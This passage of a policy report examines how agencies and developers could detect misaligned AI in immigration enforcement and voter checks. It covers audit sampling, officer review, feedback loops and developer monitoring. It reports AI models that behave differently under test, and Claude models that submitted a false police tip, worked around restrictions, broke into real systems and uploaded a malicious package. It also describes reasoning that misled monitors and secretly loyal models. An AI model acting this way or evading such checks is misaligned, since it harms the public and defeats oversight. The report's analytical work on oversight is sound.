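If a log is complete, an auditor still has to decide how much of it to read. The arithmetic is the same as for testing before deployment, except that reviewers may not recognise every bad output. If *p* is again the share of outputs that are bad, and *s* is the share of those that a reviewer would recognise, the chance of finding nothing in *n* outputs is

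(1 − *ps*)ⁿ

To have a chance *c* of finding at least one, the auditor needs this to equal 1 − *c*. Taking logarithms and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *ps*)

If one output in 10,000 is bad and reviewers recognise every bad one they see, they must check about 30,000 outputs to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. At five minutes each, this takes about 2,500 hours, or well over a year's work for one person. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad outputs, the work doubles.

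| Bad outputs | Share that reviewers recognise | Outputs to review | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | all | 299 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | all | 2,995 | 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | all | 29,956 | 2,496 |
| 1 in 10,000 | half | 59,914 | 4,993 |
| 1 in 10,000 | one in ten | 299,572 | 24,964 |

A federal agency could put in 2,500 hours of work, so the top three rows are feasible, but it might not choose to spend that time on a fault this rare. A rate of one in 10,000 would still affect 2,000 people on a list of 20 million, about the size that an ICE official described for ELITE.

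The table assumes that one discovery is enough. That is often true of misuse, such as a search for an ex-girlfriend, but a single wrong address could be an ordinary error, and an auditor would need to see several before suspecting that the model is biased towards a particular kind of mistake. If one output in 10,000 is bad, an auditor who recognises every bad output would have to read about 63,000 outputs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least three bad ones, roughly twice as many as to see at least one. Three might still be too few to show what they have in common.

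Sampling a suspect group separately, as in the Eastgate example, takes far less work. If one in 100 outputs in that group is bad, a random sample of 299 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Software can also compare every address a model extracts with the text of its source document and send only the mismatches to a person. This works well for copied text but less well for summaries, because the software would need to judge what matters, and a checker built on the same underlying model could miss the same errors.

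The value of *s* is the least certain number in the formula. It depends on what reviewers know, how much time they have and whether they can see the original evidence, so an agency would have to measure it by experiment.

### When the formula fails

The calculation assumes that every output has the same chance of being sampled, but an unlogged search has no chance. Suppose that 100 of a million outputs are bad, and that those 100 came from a tool the log omits. The log then contains 999,900 good outputs, and an auditor who reads every one will find nothing wrong. In the formula, *p* for the logged outputs is zero, so the denominator becomes ln(1), which is also zero, and no value of *n* is large enough. The FBI's auditors faced roughly this problem in 2024, because an audit of logged searches could not have included the filtering tool's unlogged ones.

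A log that omits only some bad outputs also weakens an audit. If it misses nine of every ten, the rate of bad outputs among those logged falls to about one in 100,000, and the auditor has to read ten times as many outputs for the same chance of finding a bad one.

An audit can miss a fault if the model behaves differently when it is being checked. Suppose a model gives a bad answer once in 10,000 live cases but recognises most test documents and goes wrong on only one in a million of them. An agency that planned its test around the live rate would run 29,956 documents, expecting a 95 percent chance of catching the fault. Its actual chance would be about 3 percent, and it would need about three million documents to reach 95 percent. The agency would have no way of knowing this, because it cannot measure the live rate from the test.

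For this reason, reviewing stored outputs from real cases is better than staging a test. If a model cannot edit the records or predict which cases an auditor will select six months later, it cannot behave well only in those cases. It could still choose to misbehave only in cases where mistakes are hard to recognise, such as those with smudged warrants or vague tips. That would leave *p* unchanged but push *s* towards zero, and reading more outputs in the same way would help very little. The auditor would need better evidence about each case, such as a lease or a visit to the address.

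An agency can look for unlogged searches without knowing which tool is making them. The database underneath a platform can count the records it releases, separately from the log of searches by users and models. If the database released 12,000 records in a week and the logged searches account for 9,000, something retrieved the other 3,000. The comparison would work for a filter, an alert list or an AI agent, as long as the people who maintain the database's count don't take their figures from the search log.

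## Officers' review of AI output

Agencies usually put less weight on after-the-fact audits than on having an officer look at the output and decide whether to act on it. DHS relied on that check when it exempted ELITE from the high-impact rules, saying that officers review and validate the addresses. The most detailed public account of how officers have used ELITE comes from a court case in Oregon.

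### The Woodburn raid

On October 30, 2025, immigration officers in Woodburn arrested a woman known in court papers as M-J-M-A-. ICE moved her to a detention centre in Tacoma, Washington, the same day and released her within days, after her lawyers went to court. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* reports that her petition became a class action over warrantless arrests. Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* lists nine government witnesses who testified on December 2 and 3, including JB, the deportation officer who described ELITE.

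In the transcript that 404 Media bought, JB compared the app to Google Maps and described the preference for dense areas over lone pins. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* draws on the judge's opinion of February 27, 2026, to describe the operation. ICE sent the team to an apartment complex after "intelligence" from its Portland field office. This intelligence may not have come from ELITE. In a group chat, one officer called the complex "target rich", meaning several vehicles there had owners with a criminal or "immigration nexus".

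Officers relayed number plates at random to a colleague, who ran them through a database. When a man got into a white van, they ran its plate and concluded that the registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming who was driving. The team later said it had suspected smuggling or trafficking. The judge called that claim unfounded and a pretext.

During the arrests, an officer photographed M-J-M-A- and ran the photo through Mobile Fortify, the app whose safeguards ICE had not finished. The first search returned a "similar person", and the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". The second returned a different person. According to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, both names were wrong. ICE had told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that officers should trust it over a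 birth certificate. The judge noted that only fingerprints would have established her identity.

Judge Mustafa Kasubhai found that ICE had probably broken the law by arresting people without assessing whether they were likely to escape before officers could get a warrant. He wrote that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they believed agricultural workers lived, and warned that the underlying data could point them towards people lawfully in the country. These findings are preliminary, and the government has appealed.

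### What the officers' checks could show

JB's testimony partly supports DHS. The Daily Beast quotes him as telling the court that "You still do your checks" because the app's probabilities can be wrong. The Woodburn team ran plates and scanned a face, but those checks could reveal very little about whether ELITE's addresses were right.

To check an address, an officer has to compare it with the original warrant or find out who lives there. In Biometric Update's account of Woodburn, the officers went to a complex and looked for people to arrest without doing either. When a team searches an area this way, nobody learns whether any particular pin was correct.

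The plate check would also have given much the same result if the map had been wrong. Testimony established that an "immigration nexus" could mean little more than past contact with the immigration authorities, even for people who had since become citizens. Checking random plates at any complex where many immigrants live will turn up owners who fit that description. A team sent to a false cluster, like the hypothetical one in Eastgate, might well have called it "target rich" too.

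The officers also had a reason not to spend long on doubtful results. One agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

Arrest reports could in principle fill the gap, because an auditor could compare each lead with what officers found when they arrived. OPB's *'This is sloppy work'* (2026) describes problems that would make this risky in Oregon. An officer identified as J.G. wrote in a report that he had known a man's immigration status before stopping him in Medford, but admitted on the witness stand that this was untrue. Judge Kasubhai ruled in November that he had lied. Another report placed an Oregon arrest in California, and many reports of different arrests used nearly identical wording. Kasubhai wrote that J.G.'s conduct cast doubt on the truthfulness of every such form that ICE officers had completed in the state.

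WorkersRights.News' *Judge finds ICE "routinely violated" his order against warrantless arrests in Oregon* (2026) reports from the same ruling that ICE made 504 arrests in Oregon communities between February 5 and July 31. ICE's monthly reports listed only 13 warrantless arrests from February to early August, but the judge found "significantly more". He also concluded that ICE had targeted the wrong person in one June arrest, for which the report gave the wrong vehicle and location. The man stayed in detention until September 10. ICE denied violating the court's order.

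If officers afterwards write whatever the rules require, their reports will match the leads no matter what happened at the door. Even the evidence about Woodburn has gaps. In September 2026 the court authorised questioning of people who knew about documents and data missing from JB.

Most of this is ordinary error and human misconduct. Published accounts of the testimony do not mention the language model that extracts addresses, so the case cannot show whether officers catch its mistakes. But if a model in ELITE were misaligned, its output would go to the same officers, working with the same plate searches, arrest targets and forms.

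### Experiments on reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Horowitz and Kahn tested for it in 9,000 adults in nine countries (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short training course could therefore make officers trust AI more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

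Officials do not always defer to software. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the third group being civil servants. The first two experiments found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In the second, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whichever source it came from. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a scandal over a discriminatory welfare algorithm had just been in the news.

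*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) studied Dutch police officers using a realistic mock system that recommended where to go or what to do next. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations mainly when these agreed with their own professional judgement, and adding an explanation made no difference. This tendency helps officers catch random errors, many of which look odd, but makes it harder for them to catch a consistent bias that they share with the model. If officers already expect to find targets in Eastgate, they will question the false pins there less than those elsewhere, and the errors they report will make the model look less biased than it is.

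Medicine provides clearer estimates of how much wrong advice reduces accuracy. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the figure fell to about 20 percent for inexperienced radiologists, 25 percent for moderately experienced ones and 45 percent for the most experienced.

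Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar trial with a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For one group, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the other group.

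These results may not apply directly to ICE. A radiologist can see the scan, whereas an officer looking at a pin may have no other evidence, so officers could do worse. But officers such as JB already expect the app to be wrong fairly often, which could make them more careful. If ICE's reviewers recognised only one bad output in five, roughly as the inexperienced radiologists did, then by the audit formula they would have to read about five times as many outputs.

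The experiments tested whether participants got each case right. This is easier than detecting misalignment, because no participant had to notice that the errors had something in common.

Evidence from real operations is rarer. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of the missile strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 and killed more than 150 people. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on AI. Earlier reporting had pointed to outdated targeting data. The review is unreleased and concerns a war rather than domestic surveillance, so it supports only the modest conclusion that a chain of human approvals can let stale data through even when lives are at stake.

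In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight they require, yet the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. Green proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. For ELITE, useful first evidence would be the share of addresses that officers reject and the share of those rejections that turn out to be correct, but DHS has published neither figure.

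### People whom nobody flagged

Even perfect reviewers see only what the system shows them. Suppose ICE receives 1,000 urgent tips in a month. The model puts 900 of them at the top of the list and files the other 100 as routine because they all concern one company that it has learned to favour. Analysts read the 900, agree that every one is urgent, and conclude that the model works very well.

Two standard measures separate what the analysts know from what they don't:

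precision = urgent tips flagged / all tips flagged = 900 / 900 = 100 percent

recall = urgent tips flagged / all urgent tips = 900 / 1,000 = 90 percent

Analysts learn from their daily work what share of the tips flagged by the model deserved attention. To calculate what share of the deserving tips it missed, someone would have to read tips it did not flag, which the ranking is meant to make unnecessary. For the same reason, officers would have difficulty detecting a model with a secret loyalty that kept certain people off a list of leads. Every remaining lead could be accurate, so an officer who checked them all would find nothing wrong.

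An agency can estimate recall by having staff read a random sample of low-ranked tips. If the 100 misfiled tips sit among 100,000 routine ones, the audit formula gives a sample of about 3,000, which is a manageable amount of desk work. Measuring missed targets in the field would be harder to justify, because officers would have to visit randomly chosen homes. For most purposes, an agency could reread a sample of documents instead.

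### How visits create their own evidence

The missing outcomes do more damage when the results of one operation help choose the next. Suppose people in two areas, A and B, commit the offence in question at the same rate, but the database happens to start with 60 recorded cases in A and 40 in B. The agency makes ten visits a week, all to the area with the higher count, and half of its visits find a new case.

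| Week | Cases in A | Cases in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 110 | 40 | 73% |
| 20 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 60 | 360 | 40 | 90% |

A reviewer who checked every new case would correctly confirm that it is real, but the database becomes more misleading every week because nobody goes to B.

Splitting the visits in proportion to the counts seems fairer, but it does not correct the error either. Suppose each visit goes to A with a probability equal to A's current share. The next case found will be in A with a probability of 0.6, which makes the counts 61 and 40, and otherwise in B, which makes them 60 and 41. A's expected share is then

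0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 0.6

The same calculation applies after every later case. The share may rise or fall by chance, but it has no tendency to move towards the true figure of one half.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) gives a general mathematical model of these loops, treating the database as an urn of coloured balls with one colour for each area. Police draw a ball to decide where to go, and if they find a crime there, they return the ball with another of the same colour. If the true crime rates differ even slightly, the area with the higher rate eventually receives almost all the visits. Adding crimes that residents report reduces this effect but does not remove it.

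The proposed remedy is to correct for how often police visit each area, so that a case found in a rarely visited place counts for more. In the simple example, an agency that made eight visits a week to A and two to B would find about four cases in A and one in B. A would still have more cases in total, but both places would have 0.5 cases per visit. The correction needs at least a few visits to B, because with no visits there is nothing to adjust.

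Such a loop could continue without the model that started it. Suppose a misaligned model caused the original gap of 20 cases, and the agency replaced the model a month later. Even if the new model were faultless, the gap would keep growing as long as the visits followed the higher count. An auditor would find no bias in the new model and would confirm that the recent cases were genuine.

It is unclear whether ELITE works like this, because no published document shows how arrests change its map. Deportations should remove people from the map, which would have the opposite effect. But an arrest is a contact with the immigration authorities, so someone ICE arrests by mistake and releases could acquire an "immigration nexus" they did not have before. M-J-M-A- returned to Oregon after her release. Under the broad definition given in court, she would presumably now qualify for a pin, whatever records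 ICE held about her earlier.

### What an independent record adds

A check is informative only if its result would probably differ depending on whether the lead was right. In terms of odds,

odds after the check = odds before × (chance of confirming a right address / chance of confirming a wrong one)

Suppose 800 of 1,000 addresses are right, so that the odds for each are 4 to 1. An officer could search the platform again, which usually returns the same answer, or ask the landlord who holds the lease. With invented but plausible figures, the two checks compare as follows:

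| | Second search in the platform | Landlord's lease |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of confirming a right address | 99% | 95% |
| Chance of confirming a wrong address | 90% | 5% |
| Wrong addresses exposed, out of 200 | 20 | 190 |
| Right addresses wrongly doubted, out of 800 | 8 | 40 |
| Chance that a confirmed address is right | 81% | 99% |

The second search barely improves on the 80 percent the officer started with, even though it feels like corroboration. The 20 mistakes it catches will mostly be one-off slips, because a consistent bias will usually reappear in the second search. Checking the lease produces more false alarms, but it exposes enough errors for someone to see what they have in common.

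### Citizens flagged by SAVE

American election offices have provided a test of this kind since 2025. Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) is a DHS tool that agencies once used mostly to check immigrants' eligibility for public benefits. Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?* traces its expansion to an executive order of March 25, 2025, which required DHS to give states free access to federal systems for checking voters' citizenship. States began running whole voter rolls through SAVE and sending flagged names to county officials.

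In Boone County, Missouri, the clerk's staff looked up the original registration form of a man SAVE had flagged as a noncitizen. The form had the initials of a colleague who had helped him register at his naturalisation ceremony. More than half of the county's flagged voters later proved to be citizens. The Texas Tribune found similar errors affecting at least 87 voters in 29 Texas counties. In Duval County, all three people SAVE had flagged were citizens.

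These local files exposed errors because they did not come from SAVE. Someone else had made them for another purpose, often with the voter present. They would have exposed a misaligned model's wrong answer just as well as they exposed an outdated federal record, although the reported errors involved joined databases and show no sign of a misaligned model.

A very accurate system can still be wrong about half the people it flags. Suppose a state has a million registered voters, 100 of them noncitizens, and a tool flags all 100 along with one in every 10,000 citizens. It will also flag about 100 citizens, so about half of its flags will be wrong even though it classified 99.99 percent of voters correctly.

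The Washington Times (2026) reported that DHS had lowered its accuracy target for SAVE from 99 to 97 percent, and that the official accuracy rate fell from 99 percent in 2024 to 98 percent in 2025. This rate measures how often agency staff verified records correctly in manual reviews. It therefore provides a rare published error rate for human reviewers, but it does not show what share of flagged voters are citizens.

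Other officials have been slow to distinguish flags from confirmed cases. *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (NPR, 2025) reports that a senior Justice Department official announced that checks of 47.5 million voter records had found "several thousand noncitizens". When NPR asked whether these were confirmed or only potential noncitizens, the department declined to comment and the agency that runs SAVE did not answer. Florida's secretary of state did not tell PolitiFact how many citizens the tool had wrongly flagged there.

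Texas officials saw the corrections as a success. A spokesperson told The Texas Tribune that the process was "working exactly as it should" because counties had proved citizenship for "a handful of these voters". That is fair for the voters whom counties cleared, but the state told counties to remove anyone who did not respond to a letter within 30 days. A citizen who missed the letter would be removed just as a noncitizen would, and a tally of removals would count the mistake as a correct flag.

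The clerks' review has the same blind spot as the tip line. The clerks examined only the names that SAVE sent them, so they could not discover noncitizens it had missed.

### Conditions under which review works

The Texas errors averaged three per county, too few for most clerks to recognise a pattern. The pattern became visible when people, including reporters and state officials, combined the counties' results. The Texas Tribune reports that Jane Nelson, then the secretary of state, wrote to the federal agency that runs SAVE in April 2026, after county officials had found wrongly flagged citizens. In May, the secretary of state's office also asked the state's Department of Public Safety for a review, which took about six weeks.

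County clerks had advantages that the Woodburn officers lacked. They had their own files, usually a short list of names, and weeks to check it. The people SAVE flagged could respond before anything happened. When a clerk cleared someone, others could also count that result, whereas an officer who privately decides that a pin is wrong may drive to the next one without recording the error.

ICE could reproduce some of this without warning the people it plans to arrest. Its officers, like the skip tracers it already pays, could record whether the person lived at each address they visit, separately from whether the visit led to an arrest. Analysts could then use the original warrants to identify which failures the model caused.

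When reviewers check the model's address extraction against a sample of warrants, they could type in each address before seeing the model's version, so that they can't defer to it. This works less well for summaries, because two people may summarise the same tip differently. A reviewer could still list the facts that need urgent attention and check whether the model's summary includes them.

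## What the model's developer can see and change after deployment

When an officer rejects a bad address, the model that produced it doesn't change, so it will probably misread the next similar warrant too unless someone retrains, restricts or replaces it. An agency can restrict or replace a commercial model, but usually only the developer can retrain it. Developers can also look for faults in ways that agencies can't, provided they can see what the model is doing.

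### How developers look for faults

Before releasing a model, a developer gives it many staged tasks and reads both its answers and its chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce as they work. Some developers also examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent information internally. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this that the researchers built at Anthropic. They trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words, and another copy to reconstruct the activations from the words alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description has probably captured much of the information in the activations.

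Anthropic used the tool to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool's descriptions revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. ICE could not detect such cases by comparing a model's addresses with warrants, because reading activations requires access to the running model's internals.

After deployment, a developer relies heavily on monitors to catch a model's misbehaviour. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that good monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, and can trigger a safeguard or a human review. Some monitors act immediately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), published after the company's models had broken into real computer systems during tests, describes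 a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Other monitors review stored transcripts, which is too late to prevent harm but lets staff look for behaviour that nobody had considered at the time.

A developer that finds a fault can add a filter, change how it trains the next model, or withdraw the current one.

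### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site that collects tips. The model filled in and submitted a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them.

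Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which grouped the tip with similar cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained data that was behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House. Stan reported in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) that the models had also filed visa forms and that the White House now requires disclosure. Anthropic cut off live web access in all its internal tests, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026).

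Anthropic attributed most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. A single false tip could be a random error, but a habit of working around restrictions is systematic. Nobody at the company intended it, so it counts as misalignment in the sense used here, even though the harm was slight. The false-tip case is also unusually close to the systems ICE uses, because a language model summarises the tips people send to ICE. A plausible false tip could pass from one model to another before a person saw it.

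The police had the tip all along, but they had no reason to trace a piece of spam to a language model. Anthropic had the transcript that showed where it came from. The police didn't learn this for more than two months, even though conditions for finding it were about as favourable as a developer could hope for. The company was testing its own model, and no customer's contract or secrecy rule stood in the way.

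### A search through 481 million transcripts

A more serious fault took longer to discover. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but misconfigured test environments let them reach the real internet.

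Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident, a break-in from January. They then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

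Spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would take one person about 770,000 hours, or some 400 years of full-time work, so developers have little choice but to use models to review model transcripts. Reviewers could not find problems in transcripts missing from the first search, just as the FBI's auditors could not find problems in queries that were never logged. But Anthropic was better placed than the auditors because it had kept the records and could go back to them.

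The wider search worked partly because a break-in leaves distinctive traces, such as public web addresses. A model that favours the Eastgate neighbourhood would leave no such traces. Each transcript would contain a warrant, a plausible address and perhaps a sentence of explanation, so the developer would have to suspect the bias before it could search for it.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this reasoning and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Its researchers later reran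 parts of the transcript with altered evidence. The model acted much the same when given clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September, the researchers had concluded that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the incident. Its new monitors that block actions in real time catch this behaviour reliably. Monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards would have missed it, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is therefore not an independent record, just as a second search in ELITE would not be. An address extractor that gave a fluent reason for each doubtful choice might similarly satisfy a monitor or an officer.

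The repair was also incomplete. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in its training process. When it recreated the situation as a test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models were willing to about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic had not caught the problem in its audits before release because it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real.

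Some faults are much easier to fix than to find. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outside tip in April 2026 alerted the company that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. The flaw had been open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it. This was misuse rather than misalignment, and revoking a key is far simpler than retraining a model. Even so, when a developer runs the system itself, finding a problem may take much longer than stopping it.

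### Models that write down less of their reasoning

Monitors that read a model's words may become less useful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, worry that models will do more of their thinking outside their chain of thought. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

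The alternative is to monitor the model's activations. Lindsey's December 2026 update describes progress in translating activations into text, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to serve as the main defence. Checking the training data beforehand won't make up for this, because Anthropic researchers showed in October 2026 that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

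An agency that uses a proprietary model through a vendor can read the model's outputs without the developer's help. If outputs become less revealing, detecting misalignment will depend more on examining activations, and the agency will usually have neither the access nor the specialists to do that. A later model could then be harder for the agency to check than the one it replaced, even if the agency's procedures stayed the same.

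### What Anthropic can see on classified networks

Anthropic has said in court that it cannot see or change Claude once the model is deployed on the Pentagon's classified networks, where it has been in use since June 2024. The statement came during a dispute that began over surveillance.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, in his February *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* described the designation as historically reserved for American adversaries.

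Anthropic's 96-page court filing of April 22 addressed whether the company could interfere with Claude during military operations. Newsday reported that Anthropic said it cannot manipulate the model after deployment on classified networks. Miller and Swift (2026), in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, report that the company said it no longer has any access. According to Axios, Anthropic also told the court that it cannot see how the military uses the model, but that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

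Anthropic had an interest in saying this, because the less control it has, the weaker the case for calling it a risk. The government disputed the claim, but it is technically plausible, since a classified network is cut off from the public internet and outsiders can't simply log in.

If Anthropic's description is accurate, none of the methods it used on its own transcripts would work inside the network. If a model invented an intelligence tip there, the only record would be on the network, where Anthropic could not search for it. If the company found the same tendency elsewhere, it could warn the Pentagon but could not correct the deployed copy. Someone on the government's side would have to install a new version.

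Testing before deployment can make up for some of this. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5's hacking ability, with internet access deliberately on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The government testers found this themselves, and at that rate, even ten runs would have had about a 90 percent chance of including a case. A fault that appears once in 10,000 documents would take far larger samples to find, which is why testing ELITE's extractor is so laborious. Anthropic then reviewed the institute's transcripts to work out why the model had acted this way, which it could do because the institute ran the tests outside a classified network.

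### The government's case

The Pentagon, by contrast, sees a developer's influence as the danger. According to Eastman's (2026) summary in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on a conservative legal blog, the Pentagon argues that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

The lack of a remote switch removes only part of that worry. Before handing over a model, its developer can train it to refuse certain tasks or, in the worst case, to favour certain people. The secretly loyal models described by Davidson and colleagues would need no connection to their maker after delivery. A customer who knows about a published restriction can choose another supplier, but a government that can't inspect a model's training has to take the developer's word that there are no hidden restrictions.

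On September 25, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the court's finding of "ample support" for the label. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the majority was referring to the Pentagon's conclusion that continued integration of Claude presented a national security risk. Newsday reported that Anthropic had won a separate case on the same issues in a San Francisco federal court before its April filing.

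Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive. In the petition, Anthropic also objected that the Pentagon skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. By November 20, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that day that it probably would, because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

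The ruling concerns the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier, so it doesn't forbid developers from monitoring models on government systems, but it may discourage them from trying. A developer that asks for access to look for faults is asking for some of the influence that the Pentagon treated as a risk, so a competitor that doesn't ask for access will look safer to a procurement officer.

### What "any lawful use" leaves open

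A clause that permits any lawful use would allow a government agency to use a model for lawful surveillance that the developer dislikes. Amodei objects that the law has fallen behind, since the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Defenders of the clause can reply that elected legislators should close that gap by statute rather than leave it to a company's usage policy.

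That disagreement is mostly about misuse, or about uses that critics think should be unlawful. The clause does little to address misalignment, which can affect even a lawful search. A ban on mass surveillance would not help the family at 14 Alder Street either, because the officers were looking for one named man.

To know whether anyone could find and fix such a fault, one would have to read other parts of the contract. The same applies to the deal OpenAI made with the military after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The important terms are whether the developer receives any transcripts or error reports, who tests a new version, how soon the customer must install a correction, and whether the developer must tell the customer about faults it finds elsewhere. A contract could include all or none of these duties, whether it allows every lawful use or prohibits mass surveillance.

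A developer's duty to tell agencies about flaws it finds elsewhere is easy to overlook. Suppose a developer learns from its commercial customers that a model tends to guess when a document is incomplete. An agency using the same model to read warrants needs to know this, even if the developer has never seen a warrant.

### Access without control

Giving a developer access creates risks for the public as well as for officials. A developer that could read ICE's queries would hold sensitive information about people who never agreed to share it, and its staff could misuse that information. A developer that could alter the model at will could influence whom officers look for, even though it answers to shareholders rather than voters. It might also block policies it disliked. People who welcome a company's veto over surveillance might object if the company used it to protect its friends.

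Shutting the developer out has a drawback too, because the developer and the agency each have evidence the other lacks. ICE has the warrants and can find out who lives at an address, but it usually can't examine the model's training or activations. The developer can examine both, but doesn't know where anyone lives. In the Eastgate case, ICE might notice an odd cluster without knowing what caused it, while the developer might know that the model tends to fill in missing information but not that 200 pins had landed in one neighbourhood.

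They could combine these halves without giving the developer access to the platform. ICE could write a few dozen fictional warrants with the town left out, confirm that its copy of the model sends them to Eastgate, and pass them to the developer. The developer could then reproduce the fault on its own computers, look for the cause and test a correction, without any real person's record leaving the agency. This works only after someone has noticed the cluster, so it helps much more with correction than with detection.

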